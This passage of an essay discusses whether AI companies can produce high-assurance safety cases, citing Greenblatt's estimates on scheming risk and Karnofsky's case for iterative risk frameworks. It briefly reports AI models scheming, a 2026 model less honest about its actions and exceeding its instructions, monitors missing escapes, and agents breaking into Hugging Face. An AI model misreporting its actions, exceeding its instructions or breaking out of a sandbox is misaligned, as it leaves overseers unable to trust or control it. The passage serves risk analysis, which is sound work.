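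### Whether companies will produce high-assurance safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will be able to make high-assurance safety cases for the most dangerous systems. He defines such a case as a thorough argument that the existential risk from a company is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime. If, within four years, a company built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, he thinks companies would have less than a 20% chance of producing such a case.

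One reason is that the company would have to protect the model from the most determined hacking operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage this in time. The other main reason is that the model might be scheming. Even if all the evidence turned out well, he could imagine still putting the chance of this at 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence or safeguards that reduced the risk about twelvefold. One option is to show that the model could do little harm even if it were scheming, but Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction by this route would be too costly for a competitive company.

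He adds that a model may well be safe even if nobody can show it. Someone could reasonably think it 80% likely that a model is not scheming, and be unable to become much more confident than that even if the model is in fact harmless. They can report a credence of 80%, but have no basis for asserting that the model is safe.

Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case, because waiting for one could take years and leave them behind their competitors. He thinks the more responsible companies often should go ahead, since they could use their models to reduce the risk from other companies. He therefore favors research that measures risk and could produce clear evidence of danger, rather than tests that would matter only if they came out well. Lowering the standard to a 5% risk would make a safety case easier to write, but he thinks it would barely change what companies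 do.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence that companies will slow down. It paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than the previous model and more likely to exceed its instructions. But Greenblatt expected companies to accept short delays. A two-week pause is very different from waiting years for a high-assurance case, and OpenAI could keep selling the previous model in the meantime.

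Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should not wait for that degree of rigour before they start. He defends early commitments that are vague and poorly justified, as long as companies improve them quickly, because he fears that a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades. He would prefer critics to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, rather than complain about a lack of rigour.

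This is a good reason for OpenAI to publish incomplete guidelines, but it does not justify confident conclusions in the meantime. In an early safety case, OpenAI could say that it has not yet measured how often its monitors miss an escape, and give a date by which it will. Revision also works best for harms that a company can survive and learn from. OpenAI changed its approach to sandboxing after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but no company could count on a second attempt after the kind of catastrophe Greenblatt has in mind.
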